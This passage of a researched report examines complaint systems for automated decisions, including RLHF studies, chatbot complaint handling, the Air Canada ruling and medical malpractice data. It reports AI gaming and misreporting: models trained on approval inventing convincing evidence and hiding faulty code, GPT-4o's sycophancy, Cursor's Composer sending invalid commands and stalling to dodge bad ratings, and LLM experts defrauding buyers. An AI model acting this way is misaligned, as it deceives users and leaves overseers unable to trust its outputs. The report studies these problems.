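| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct results barely increased. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones, so they were not putting in less effort.

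A later re-examination of the code considerably weakens this result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training software cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never received the texts. When the critics supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training raised the share of correct answers from 49 to 72 per cent. However, they reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators.

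The original researchers replied, in the forum version *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that such cuts are common in popular training software. They argued that real people don't have time to check long documents either.

The critics are right that the experiment does not show that ordinary training makes models misleading. At most, it supports the narrower claim that a model that cannot do a task learns to sound convincing if its judge cannot check the answer. Even that may depend on the model. When the critics restored the cuts but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The critics still accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had also worked on the booking experiment.

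*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested two Llama models and reports that training on human ratings systematically made them more indifferent to the truth. As a remedy, *RLHS* (2025) showed raters a simulation of what happened after they took the model's advice, before they rated it. Models trained on these later ratings served people better than models trained on immediate ones, both in simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people. Complaints about outcomes have the same advantage over a thumbs-up, since people make them after the consequences occur.

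### Deployed systems

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows the problem in a product that millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

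Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reaction. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback.

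Users' clicks had favoured the update, but users also complained that it was too flattering. A click rates one answer, and a flattering answer may be pleasant to receive. People who compared screenshots could see that the model flattered everyone. The reward that shaped the update did not include their posts, so the posts could contradict it.

The developers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, continuously train their model Composer on how its users react. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up fell by 3.13 per cent, and that users kept more of the model's edits. Both results suggest a real improvement.

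But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The developers corrected the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after they noticed that the model was editing less and less.

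Meta had a similar problem with the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. With real users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a large gap between the two scores, or an unusually high score on either, as a warning. This check protects engagement, but an engaging chatbot can still give wrong answers.

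### Hassle and labels without AI

Organisations suppressed complaints long before they had language models. In a 2019 economic model, the marketing scholars Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu showed that a company can save money by giving its first line of customer service little authority to pay. Customers with smaller claims then decide that asking for someone more senior isn't worth the trouble, so the company records few disputes without having to refuse anyone. A chatbot that handles complaints can add the same kind of hassle at almost no cost.

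An organisation's choice of categories can also improve its figures. Robodebt staff recorded successful disputes as reassessments, and a credit bureau returned complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud. The broken commands in Composer worked in a similar way, because failures can easily be moved into any category that the organisation doesn't count.

An agency that leaves most of its calls unanswered, as Michigan's did, will record few complaints even if no one intends to deceive. To judge whether complaint figures are reliable, an auditor therefore has to look at how the organisation produces them, whatever its motives.

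### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep complaints out of the reward. Developers can still read them to find faults, but they should use another measure to judge whether a new version is better. The GPT-4o episode supports this, because complaints that had not shaped the model exposed a fault that did not show up in the feedback clicks. It is a single case, though, and any user could see the fault.

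Training without any user feedback means giving up gains like Composer's, and OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong. Meta's team found users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward and ended up using predictions of them only to choose training examples. This still optimizes the model for users' reactions, but less strongly.

More detailed records of users' reactions can also help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that training an earlier system on a single positive reaction improved results with real users but also created an incentive to game the reward. Its method instead predicts several kinds of behaviour over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting. A lender could track repeat applications and abandoned complaint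 forms alongside completed complaints. If complaints fall while abandoned forms rise, the lender has probably made complaining harder.

Comparing complaints with random samples of decisions is the most direct way to test whether a fall in complaints reflects a fall in errors. In the lender example, complaint counts of 253 and 251 are too close to tell the two lenders apart, but one wrongly refuses 2.2 per cent of applicants and the other 1.1 per cent. Reviewing about 2,100 random decisions from before a change and 2,100 from after it would give a four in five chance of detecting a drop from 2.2 to 1.1 per cent. Reviewing only refusals would take fewer files, since approved applicants can't have been wrongly refused.

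The experiments suggest that people doing such reviews need the full record, including failed tool calls, because the booking model's messages looked fine. They also need enough time, and they should sample real cases, because the harmful behaviour towards 2 per cent of users did not appear in standard tests. Automated reviewers can help with obvious faults, but the language models that Williams and colleagues used as judges often missed subtler ones.

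Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To use such a penalty, someone must know which behaviour to penalise and be able to recognise it.

Another option is to reward the system for disclosing its errors. In the software example, a bonus *d* for showing the error makes disclosure score higher than hiding when *d* is greater than 5 − 6*p*. If raters suspect a hidden failure in one of every ten silent cases, the bonus must exceed 4.4. But if it exceeds 5, failing and admitting it scores higher than leaving the computer alone, so the model may learn to fail on purpose. If raters suspect nothing, no bonus can discourage both hiding and deliberate failure. A reward for disclosure therefore needs to be combined with some checking, so that hiding an error carries a risk.

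OpenAI researchers avoided part of this difficulty in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). They had a model write a separate report on its conduct after each answer and rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the answer's score. When the model had lied or left out its shortcomings in the answer, it often admitted this in the report, and training modestly improved the honesty of the reports.

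A lender could apply the same principle to its staff and software. Errors they reported themselves would not count against their performance targets, but errors found by random review would count in full.

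## Case and ombudsman reports: AI chatbots that handle complaints

Many companies and public bodies now send people to a chatbot before, or instead of, a member of staff. Someone who wants to complain about an automated decision may therefore have to explain the problem to a second automated system. If that system does not pass complaints on, nobody can look for patterns in them.

### Where a complaint can disappear

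Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because its software misread her payslip. She opens the chat window on the lender's website and types "I don't understand why you turned me down".

| Step | What the bot should do | How the error can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Treat the message as a complaint, although she didn't use the word | It treats the message as a question and lists the lending criteria |
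| Answer | Find out what happened to her application | It gives a plausible but wrong reason, and she accepts it |
| Record | Save the complaint with her case number | She gives up halfway, and the system saves nothing |
| Classify | File it under "income misread" | It files it under "general enquiries" |
| Hand over or close | Pass it to someone who can open her file | It invites her to apply again and marks the chat as resolved |

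If a chatbot misclassifies a complaint, someone can correct the record later, but a complaint lost before classification leaves no record to find. A chatbot can also hide an error by solving the person's immediate problem. If it lets a loan applicant upload her payslip again and then approves the loan, she has no reason to complain, and the lender doesn't learn that its software misreads that type of payslip.

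In the worked example, the disadvantaged group G makes up 10 per cent of the applicants and files 12.8 per cent of the complaints. If a chatbot loses 60 per cent of all complaints, G's share stays the same, but the statistical test needs two and a half times as many decisions to detect the error. If the chatbot instead loses 70 per cent of G's complaints and 60 per cent of the others, perhaps because more of G's members write in a second language, G's share falls to 9.9 per cent and the test can't detect the error however long it runs.

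Companies often judge customer-service bots by the share of conversations that end without a member of staff getting involved, so a customer who gives up counts as a success.

### What ombudsmen and customers report

The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026) reports that 28 Belgian ombudsman services issued a joint warning in October 2026 that people were getting stuck in web forms and chatbots and often gave up on asserting their rights. The telecom ombudsman said that callers were "regularly trapped in an endless AI loop" and never reached a person. The federal ombudsman added that highly educated people with good digital skills were getting stuck too.

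The services received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in 2025, nearly 10,000 more than in 2024. These figures cover only people who reached an ombudsman, not those who gave up. The rise may also have other causes. Business AM's *AI-klachten overbelasten Belgische klanten- en ombudsdiensten* (2026) reported that long AI-written complaints full of irrelevant legal jargon were overloading Belgian complaint services. The Flemish ombudsman is developing a tool that guides people towards short, factual complaints.

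According to Malay Mail (2025), the Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, reported a "rapid increase" in complaints about chatbots in 2025, and the data protection authority said that dissatisfied customers often ended up with another chatbot. In August 2026 the Dutch consumer association, the Consumentenbond, published a survey of more than 10,000 people. Seven in ten of those who had used a chatbot got no answer to their question, and many then found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee, according to Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026). The association's panel may be more critical than the average customer, and the survey covered customer service in general, so the share among people with complaints could be higher or lower.

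In 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users said that Meta had wrongly suspended their accounts, some for alleged child sexual exploitation. The BBC reported that summer on users whose accounts Meta restored only after journalists raised their cases with its press office. Meta admitted a fault that affected Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. The BBC's cases show that some users with valid complaints could not get their suspensions reversed through the appeal system, but could with help from an outsider who had access to Meta's staff. They do not show how many suspensions were wrong.

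### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Chatbots can also cause the error that people complain about. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price, applied within a week and got no refund.

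According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat in February 2023. Three days later an employee conceded that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the bot. The airline still refused the refund. Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this argument because the bot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

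The error was probably systematic, since anyone who asked the same question might have received the same answer. Moffatt discovered it because the bot had promised too much and the airline then refused to pay. If the bot had wrongly told customers that they had no right to a discount, most would have believed it and paid the full fare. The screenshot mattered too, because it recorded what the bot had said. The Consumentenbond also checked the customer service of 100 companies and found that at 35 of them customers could not save their conversation with the chatbot.

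### When the same model decides and reviews

A lender could use the same language model to assess applications and to review complaints about them. A second run corrects some mistakes, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose 100 people complain after being wrongly refused. Fifty were refused because of an error that the model makes in 10% of runs on such a file. The other 50 were refused because of a type of payslip that it misreads in 95% of runs.

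On the second run the model corrects about 45 of the slips but only two or three of the misread payslips. About 52 wrongful refusals still stand, nine in ten of them caused by the systematic error. The model reverses only 5 per cent of the payslip refusals, which an auditor could easily mistake for a sign that they were sound.

Using a different model for the review helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

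Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade the answers of others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked as correct any mistake it would also have made. Better models make fewer errors, but a second model is less likely to notice the ones that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions, which are closer to what a complaint reviewer has to decide. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it.

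The most recent tests of AI reviewers come from programming. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers of paired programs. Each pair contained a correct program and a faulty one, both written by the same model for the same request. Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the faulty programs. The other three were strict and rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. In a complaint system, a lenient reviewer would leave most wrongful refusals in place, while a strict one would overturn many sound decisions.

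Models also tend to correct fewer errors when they review their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that when models could correct an error presented as someone else's, they failed to correct the same error in their own output 64.5 per cent of the time. Prompting them to reconsider reduced these failures by 89 per cent on average. A lender could therefore start each review in a new session and present the decision as someone else's. This would not help with the misread payslips, because the model misreads them no matter who is said to have made the decision.

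The evidence for mixing models in review is moderately encouraging. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts and had models look for them. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors. When a model from another company did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from mixing. A single review by the strongest outside model was not significantly better than one by the original model in a new session.

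A small experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found a clearer advantage for an outside reviewer. A model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35 per cent of the correct ones, and 15 per cent of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43 per cent for a reviewer from another model family.

### What a chatbot can do well

None of these experiments involved complaints, and a complainant can supply something that the first decision lacked, such as a legible payslip. Amazon's appeals system for blocked sellers uses such new information. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied appeals that one employee had rejected and a more senior one then re-examined. The senior reviewers often reversed the rejection because they had checked more, for example by looking up a supplier, rather than because they had reasoned better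 about the same documents.

A language model given only the file matched the senior reviewers' decisions in 70.8 per cent of cases. When it could also request missing evidence, agreement rose to 87.5 per cent. The full system, which compares each appeal with the checks that settled similar ones, reached 95.8 per cent. These percentages apparently come from only about 25 test cases. After Amazon put the system into use in January 2026, its recommendations matched the senior reviewers' decisions in 132 of 136 cases, and it never recommended reinstating a seller whom they kept blocked.

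This is good evidence that AI can handle routine appeals, as long as it can ask for more evidence. But the score measures agreement with Amazon's own reviewers. If they apply a mistaken rule to every seller in some category, a system that learns from their past decisions will copy the rule and still score close to 100 per cent.

Chatbots can also take complaints at any hour and in many languages, and some people may find it less embarrassing to tell a machine about debts or illness. Michigan's benefits agency left most calls unanswered, so even a mediocre bot that recorded every caller's complaint would have produced a far better record. Software can group thousands of chatbot conversations by topic, including those that people abandoned, whereas a telephone line keeps no record of callers who hang up while waiting. These are good reasons to expect more complaints and better records, but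 nobody appears to have published a trial that compares how many complaints people make through a bot with how many they make through a form or a telephone line.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that measured how AI help affects the way people classify reports. The trial asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help.

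| Share who chose the right law | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

On these figures, the single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about six times in seven. People also worked faster with it, taking a median of about three and a half minutes per post compared with almost four. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

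A chatbot's wrong suggestion distorts the complaint record as well as the individual complaint. If a lender's bot suggests the category "insufficient income" to everyone whose payslip it has misread, about half of them may accept it. The record will then show many people disputing a lending rule instead of a software fault, and an analyst who reads only the categories will investigate the rule.

### Rules on reaching a person

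Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding appeals by software alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. It covers account suspensions, but not a bank's refusal of a loan or an agency's refusal of a benefit. It also allows AI at every step before the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes chat agents that take in a user's side of the story and summarise it for a human reviewer. If the summary leaves out the detail that shows the model was wrong, the reviewer may approve the mistake. A platform could reduce that risk by showing the reviewer the user's own words and the original post.

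Other rules cover contact in general. Belgian federal departments have had to offer a telephone number, a postal address and a physical counter since the start of 2026. In the Netherlands, companies that sell online must give customers a telephone number and an email address before they sign a contract, but the Consumentenbond says many ignore the duty to display these details clearly.

Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) summarises the draft guidance on chatbots that the two Dutch regulators published on 30 November 2026. Under the draft, customers should always be able to reach an employee, and a bot that repeatedly fails to understand a customer should hand them over. Questions about illness, debt, bereavement or divorce should go to a person straight away. The regulators also want chatbots to give correct information. One study of Dutch municipal chatbots had found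 that only one answer in ten was correct. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reports the regulators' warning that people with debts who get no clear answer about a bill or a benefit may end up with more problems. The guidance is not binding, though it builds on existing law, and the public can comment until 11 January 2027.

A right to reach a person helps customers who know that the chatbot has failed, but it does little for those who believe a wrong answer, and it doesn't require the company to record complaints. A regulator could test for both problems by sending the chatbot complaints about errors the regulator knows are real, worded as ordinary customers would word them, and checking how many the company recorded and under which category.

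Until regulators do that, people can report a failed chat to an outside body. ACM's consumer desk does not settle individual cases, but it uses the reports to decide which companies to investigate, so a complaint that a company's chatbot lost can still help reveal a pattern.

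## Evidence from expert services: complaints when the reasoning is out of reach

A person whose complaint gets past the chatbot still has to say what was wrong. Unlike people who never learn of a harm, the Finnish applicant knew what the lender had decided, but he could not tell whether its reasoning was sound. Patients have been in this position with their doctors since long before automated decisions, so medicine has the longest record of laypeople complaining about experts.

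### Four kinds of decision

How much a person has to understand depends on how an error comes to light.

| How the error comes to light | Example | What the person must know to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| At once, from the outcome | A credit agency records a living person as dead | Only facts about their own life |
| Later, from what happens next | Software reads a scan as clear, and a year later the patient has advanced cancer | That the scan should have shown it |
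| Only by comparison with what would otherwise have happened | An insurer refuses a treatment, and the patient recovers slowly | How they would have recovered with the treatment |
| Never with certainty, because there is no agreed standard | A hiring tool gives an applicant a low score for "cultural fit" | The right score, on which experts disagree |

One lender can make more than one of these kinds of decision. If it approves a loan that the borrower can't afford, both of them find out when she stops paying, but if it refuses a loan that she would have repaid, there are no repayments to reveal the mistake.

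Explanations help most with errors that people can check against their own lives. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) expected explanations to help people spot mistakes, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and prepare an appeal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that few researchers have specified what an explanation must contain for someone to use it to contest a decision. Information that justifies using a model for a whole population may not be what one person needs to contest a refusal. For example, if a lender shows that its model is right 95% of the time, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether the model was wrong about her.

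### Malpractice claims in New York

The Harvard Medical Practice Study used hospital records instead of complaints to find injuries caused by negligent care. Doctors reviewed the records of a random sample of patients from New York State hospitals in 1984. From this sample, Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) estimated that there had been 27,179 negligent injuries among 2,671,863 patients, or about 1 per cent.

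Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then searched statewide records for malpractice claims by the same patients. This gave them a list of victims, as Raval had for the nine frauds. Eight of the 280 patients in the sample with negligent injuries had filed a claim, a rate of 1.5 per cent after weighting. Across the state there was one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. This ratio overstates how often patients with negligent injuries claimed, because most claims in the sample came from patients whose care the reviewers had not judged negligent.

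Suing is an expensive way to complain, so the low rate might be due more to cost than to patients' inability to recognise bad care. New Zealand provides a partial test, because patients there can complain to an independent health ombudsman. *Relationship between complaints and quality of care in New Zealand* (2006) linked the ombudsman's records to a review of hospital files from 1998. In the United States, *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000) repeated the New York comparison with 14,700 records from 1992.

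| Place and year | Injured patients | Share who sued or complained |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | Negligent injuries | 1.5% |
| Utah and Colorado, 1992 | Negligent injuries | 3% |
| New Zealand, 1998 | All injuries from medical care | 0.4% |
| New Zealand, 1998 | Serious, preventable injuries | 4% |

The last figure is very imprecise because it comes from two complaints about 48 injuries. Still, complaints were uncommon even with an ombudsman. The 5 per cent reporting rate in the worked example is, if anything, slightly high by comparison.

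The severity of the injury made a large difference to whether people complained. In New Zealand, the odds of a complaint were 11 times as high after a serious permanent injury as after a temporary one, and 18 times as high after a death. Evidently, people can question a relative's death without being able to follow the doctor's reasoning. But the groups that tended to stay silent were the same as in other complaint systems. Patients who were elderly, of Pacific ethnicity or from the most deprived areas had odds of complaining between a fifth and a third of those of other patients. In Utah and Colorado, the victims who did not sue were more often old, poor or only slightly disabled by the injury.

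### Were the claims justified?

Of the 47 New York claims in the main analysis, 8 (17 per cent) clearly involved negligence. In Utah and Colorado, reviewers found no negligence in 14 of 18 claims. If these figures are right, patients who sue are usually mistaken.

*Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* (2005) argues that the New York study was not designed to judge whether claims were valid and was too small to do so. Several claims alleged a failure to diagnose, but the reviewers worked from hospital records, which may not show a diagnosis missed at an outpatient clinic. The study's report to the state acknowledged 17 further claims that might have involved negligence, and counting them would raise the share of justified claims to about 50 per cent. The study also reported that two teams of reviewers reading the same records agreed about negligence 93 per cent of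 the time. The critique recalculates this as 73 per cent in cases where the question of negligence arose. If doctors with the full file disagree about a quarter of such cases, patients can hardly be expected to judge them more reliably.

In a larger study, *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and found no error in 37 per cent of them. Patients received money in 73 per cent of the claims where an error had caused an injury, and in 28 per cent of those where the injury had not come from an error. The process therefore sorted good claims from bad ones reasonably well, though it left 236 people with sound claims unpaid. Patients reported a bad outcome, and lawyers, insurers and medical experts then worked out whether anyone had made a mistake. The Finnish applicant and his ombudsman divided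 the work in the same way.

### What patients notice that staff miss

Patients' complaints also contain information that experts' own records lack. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) compared 5,265 patient complaints with 81,077 staff reports of safety incidents at a large London hospital over five years. Only 446 events appeared in both, and for 123 of those, staff had written the report because a patient had raised a concern.

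In their complaints about these events, patients described another 582 problems from the same period that staff had not reported. Staff had reported only 127 that patients left out. Patients said that 23.5 per cent of the problems only they had reported contributed to significant harm, while staff said this of 0.8 per cent of the problems only staff had reported. Of the events that both groups reported, patients said 78 had caused major harm or death, but staff had recorded 69 per cent of those 78 as near misses or as causing little or no harm.

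These figures don't show who was right. A hospital may have good reason to believe that a patient's death had another cause, and a complaint written months later will cover more than a short report filed after one incident. But many of the patients' observations were easy to check. One patient had waited two months for a scan result, and the staff report explained that nobody had alerted the urologist. Patients had been the first to notice the failure in 44 per cent of the cases where the two accounts fitted together like this. They had been present at every stage of their care, while each member of staff had seen only part of it.

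Hospitals do not uphold many of the complaints they investigate. *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, a study of complaints about general practice, argues that this doesn't matter for improving care, because the fact that someone felt a need to complain is informative in itself. Treating every complaint as informative is a sensible way to decide where to look for problems, but a hospital can't tell whether a ward is dangerous or only unfriendly unless it checks which complaints are right.

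### Doctors who attract complaints

If some doctors repeatedly make the same mistake, complaints about them should accumulate. Bismark, Spittal and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints*, collected 18,907 complaints that Australian patients made to health ombudsmen between 2000 and 2011. Three per cent of practising doctors accounted for 49 per cent of the complaints. A doctor's chance of receiving another complaint within a year was 38 per cent after a third complaint, 59 per cent after a fifth, and 97 per cent after ten or more.

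A regulator could use these patterns to choose whom to investigate. But the ombudsmen generally did not rule on whether a complaint had merit, so the study shows that complaints predict further complaints, not that they predict errors. Fifteen per cent of the complaints concerned the doctor's attitude or manner. The model also left out how many patients each doctor saw. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* later adjusted for working hours, and specialty still made a large difference to the risk of complaints.

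Among doctors who had already received a complaint, plastic surgeons were about twice as likely as general practitioners to receive another, and anaesthetists were about a third less likely. Patients can see the result of plastic surgery but are unconscious for much of an anaesthetist's work. This difference fits Anderson's fraud surveys, in which people complained most about what they could judge, although cosmetic patients may also have higher expectations.

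Complaint counts are useful here because a few of Australia's roughly 88,000 doctors can stand out from the rest. If all the doctors relied on one model, its recurring errors would affect every doctor's patients, and no doctor's record would look unusual.

### Credence goods

Economists call a service a *credence good* if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973, using appendix removal as an example. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

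In the usual experiment, a buyer has a problem that is either small or large, and only an expert can tell which. Each expert sets one price for a small treatment and another for a large one. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), for example, each buyer sees the prices of four experts and either approaches one of them or leaves the market. The expert diagnoses the problem, then decides which treatment to give and which to charge for. Afterwards the buyer knows only whether the problem is fixed.

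An expert can cheat by doing too little, doing more than necessary, or charging for work they did not do. If the expert does too little, the problem remains and the buyer can complain. In the other two cases the problem is solved and the buyer is satisfied. A clinic could therefore perform thousands of unnecessary operations and receive few complaints.

Experiments on expert services have tested two rules meant to stop experts from cheating buyers. *Liability* requires the expert to provide a treatment that works. *Verifiability* lets buyers see which treatment they received, so the expert cannot charge for a different one. In the best-known laboratory study, which Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published in 2011, liability made the market work much better, while verifiability had little effect. Letting experts build a reputation did not help much either.

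In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played both the experts and the buyers. Liability again solved the problem. Without it, the default model tried to defraud buyers whenever it could, but giving the models a preference for fair or efficient outcomes almost eliminated these attempts. Over 16 rounds, most buyers learned to take part, but the experts did not become more honest. Repeated dealings did not help buyers discipline the experts, because the buyers could not see what they had been sold.

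Liability works in these games because everyone can see whether the problem is still there. A liability rule could likewise make an insurer pay for a scan that its software misread. A borrower who was refused a loan has no visible failure to point to, so the rule would help her only if someone could first show that the refusal was wrong.

### When errors become rare

AI decisions may be both harder to assess and more often correct. When a system makes fewer errors, each complaint is less likely to be justified. In the table, a system makes 100,000 decisions and, as in the earlier example, 5 per cent of wronged people and 0.2 per cent of correctly treated people complain.

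| Error rate | People wronged | Justified complaints | Other complaints | Justified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 190 | 57% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 198 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| 0.1%, and only one error in five is recognisable | 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

In the last row, 20 of the 100 wronged people could recognise the error, and one of those 20 complains. The 80 who could not recognise it accept the decision.

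When the error rate falls from 5 to 0.1 per cent, errors fall by a factor of 50, but complaints fall only by about half, from 440 to 205. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* (Mello and Hemenway, 2004) describes the same effect in hospitals, treating a malpractice claim as a screening test for a rare disease. On average, a negligently injured patient is more than 20 times as likely to claim as any other patient, yet most claims are false positives because so few patients are negligently injured. On the New York estimates, about 416 of the 3,570 claims came from negligently injured patients. If hospitals had halved their negligent injuries, claims would have fallen by only about 5 per cent.

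The small share of justified complaints also affects reviewers. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a reviewer who rejected every complaint unread would be right 97.6 per cent of the time. A careful reviewer who judged 90 per cent of complaints correctly would accept four or five justified complaints and 20 unjustified ones, so more than four fifths of the accepted complaints would be about correct decisions. Managers who checked a few of them could easily conclude that the system was right and the reviewer too lenient.

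Complaints can still reveal systematic errors. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 has a type of payslip that the software always misreads, and that all 100 wronged people are in this group. They file five complaints, compared with about 0.2 expected from their share of applicants. The chance of getting five or more by luck is about two in a million, so the pattern would stand out even if an analyst checked thousands of other categories. The analyst could find it only if the lender had recorded the type of payslip. If only one in five of these applicants recognised the error, equally strong evidence would require well over a million decisions.

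### Judging an AI that knows more

Few refused applicants could tell on their own whether a complex model was right, so they depend on what others tell them. Several recent experiments have tested how well people judge AI advice in this situation.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Students in a preliminary test had answered 47 per cent of them correctly on average, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Participants then discussed five questions with an AI assistant. For some participants it always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one.

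When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been very confident in their own answer. A refused borrower usually gets no such feedback, because nobody tells her whether she would have repaid.

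Written explanations did not help people catch an AI's mistakes in an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold, with the help of an AI prediction. Adding a written explanation made them follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not improve their accuracy. The AI was right only about 67 to 76 per cent of the time, so there were many mistakes to catch.

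People are better at finding some faults than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| What the researchers had put in the reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 15.5% |
| A missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
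| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps were also the most common fault in the models' ordinary reasoning. A confident tone made readers less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as a chatbot's answers became more plausible and fluent. Training models on people's approval may strengthen this effect, since convincing errors get good ratings.

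In Park's experiment, readers who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Refused applicants seldom agree with the verdict, so they may read an explanation more critically than these participants did. However, some readers may have disagreed with the verdict because they had found the error, which could also explain the correlation.

An opposing argument helps more than a longer explanation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about scientific and technical developments that most of the public doesn't know about. Some read a debate in which two copies of the same model defended opposite answers, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Others did not improve after questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong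 one in others. With two answers to choose from, 57.6 per cent is not much better than guessing. The best result, 65.3 per cent, came from groups whose votes the researchers weighted.

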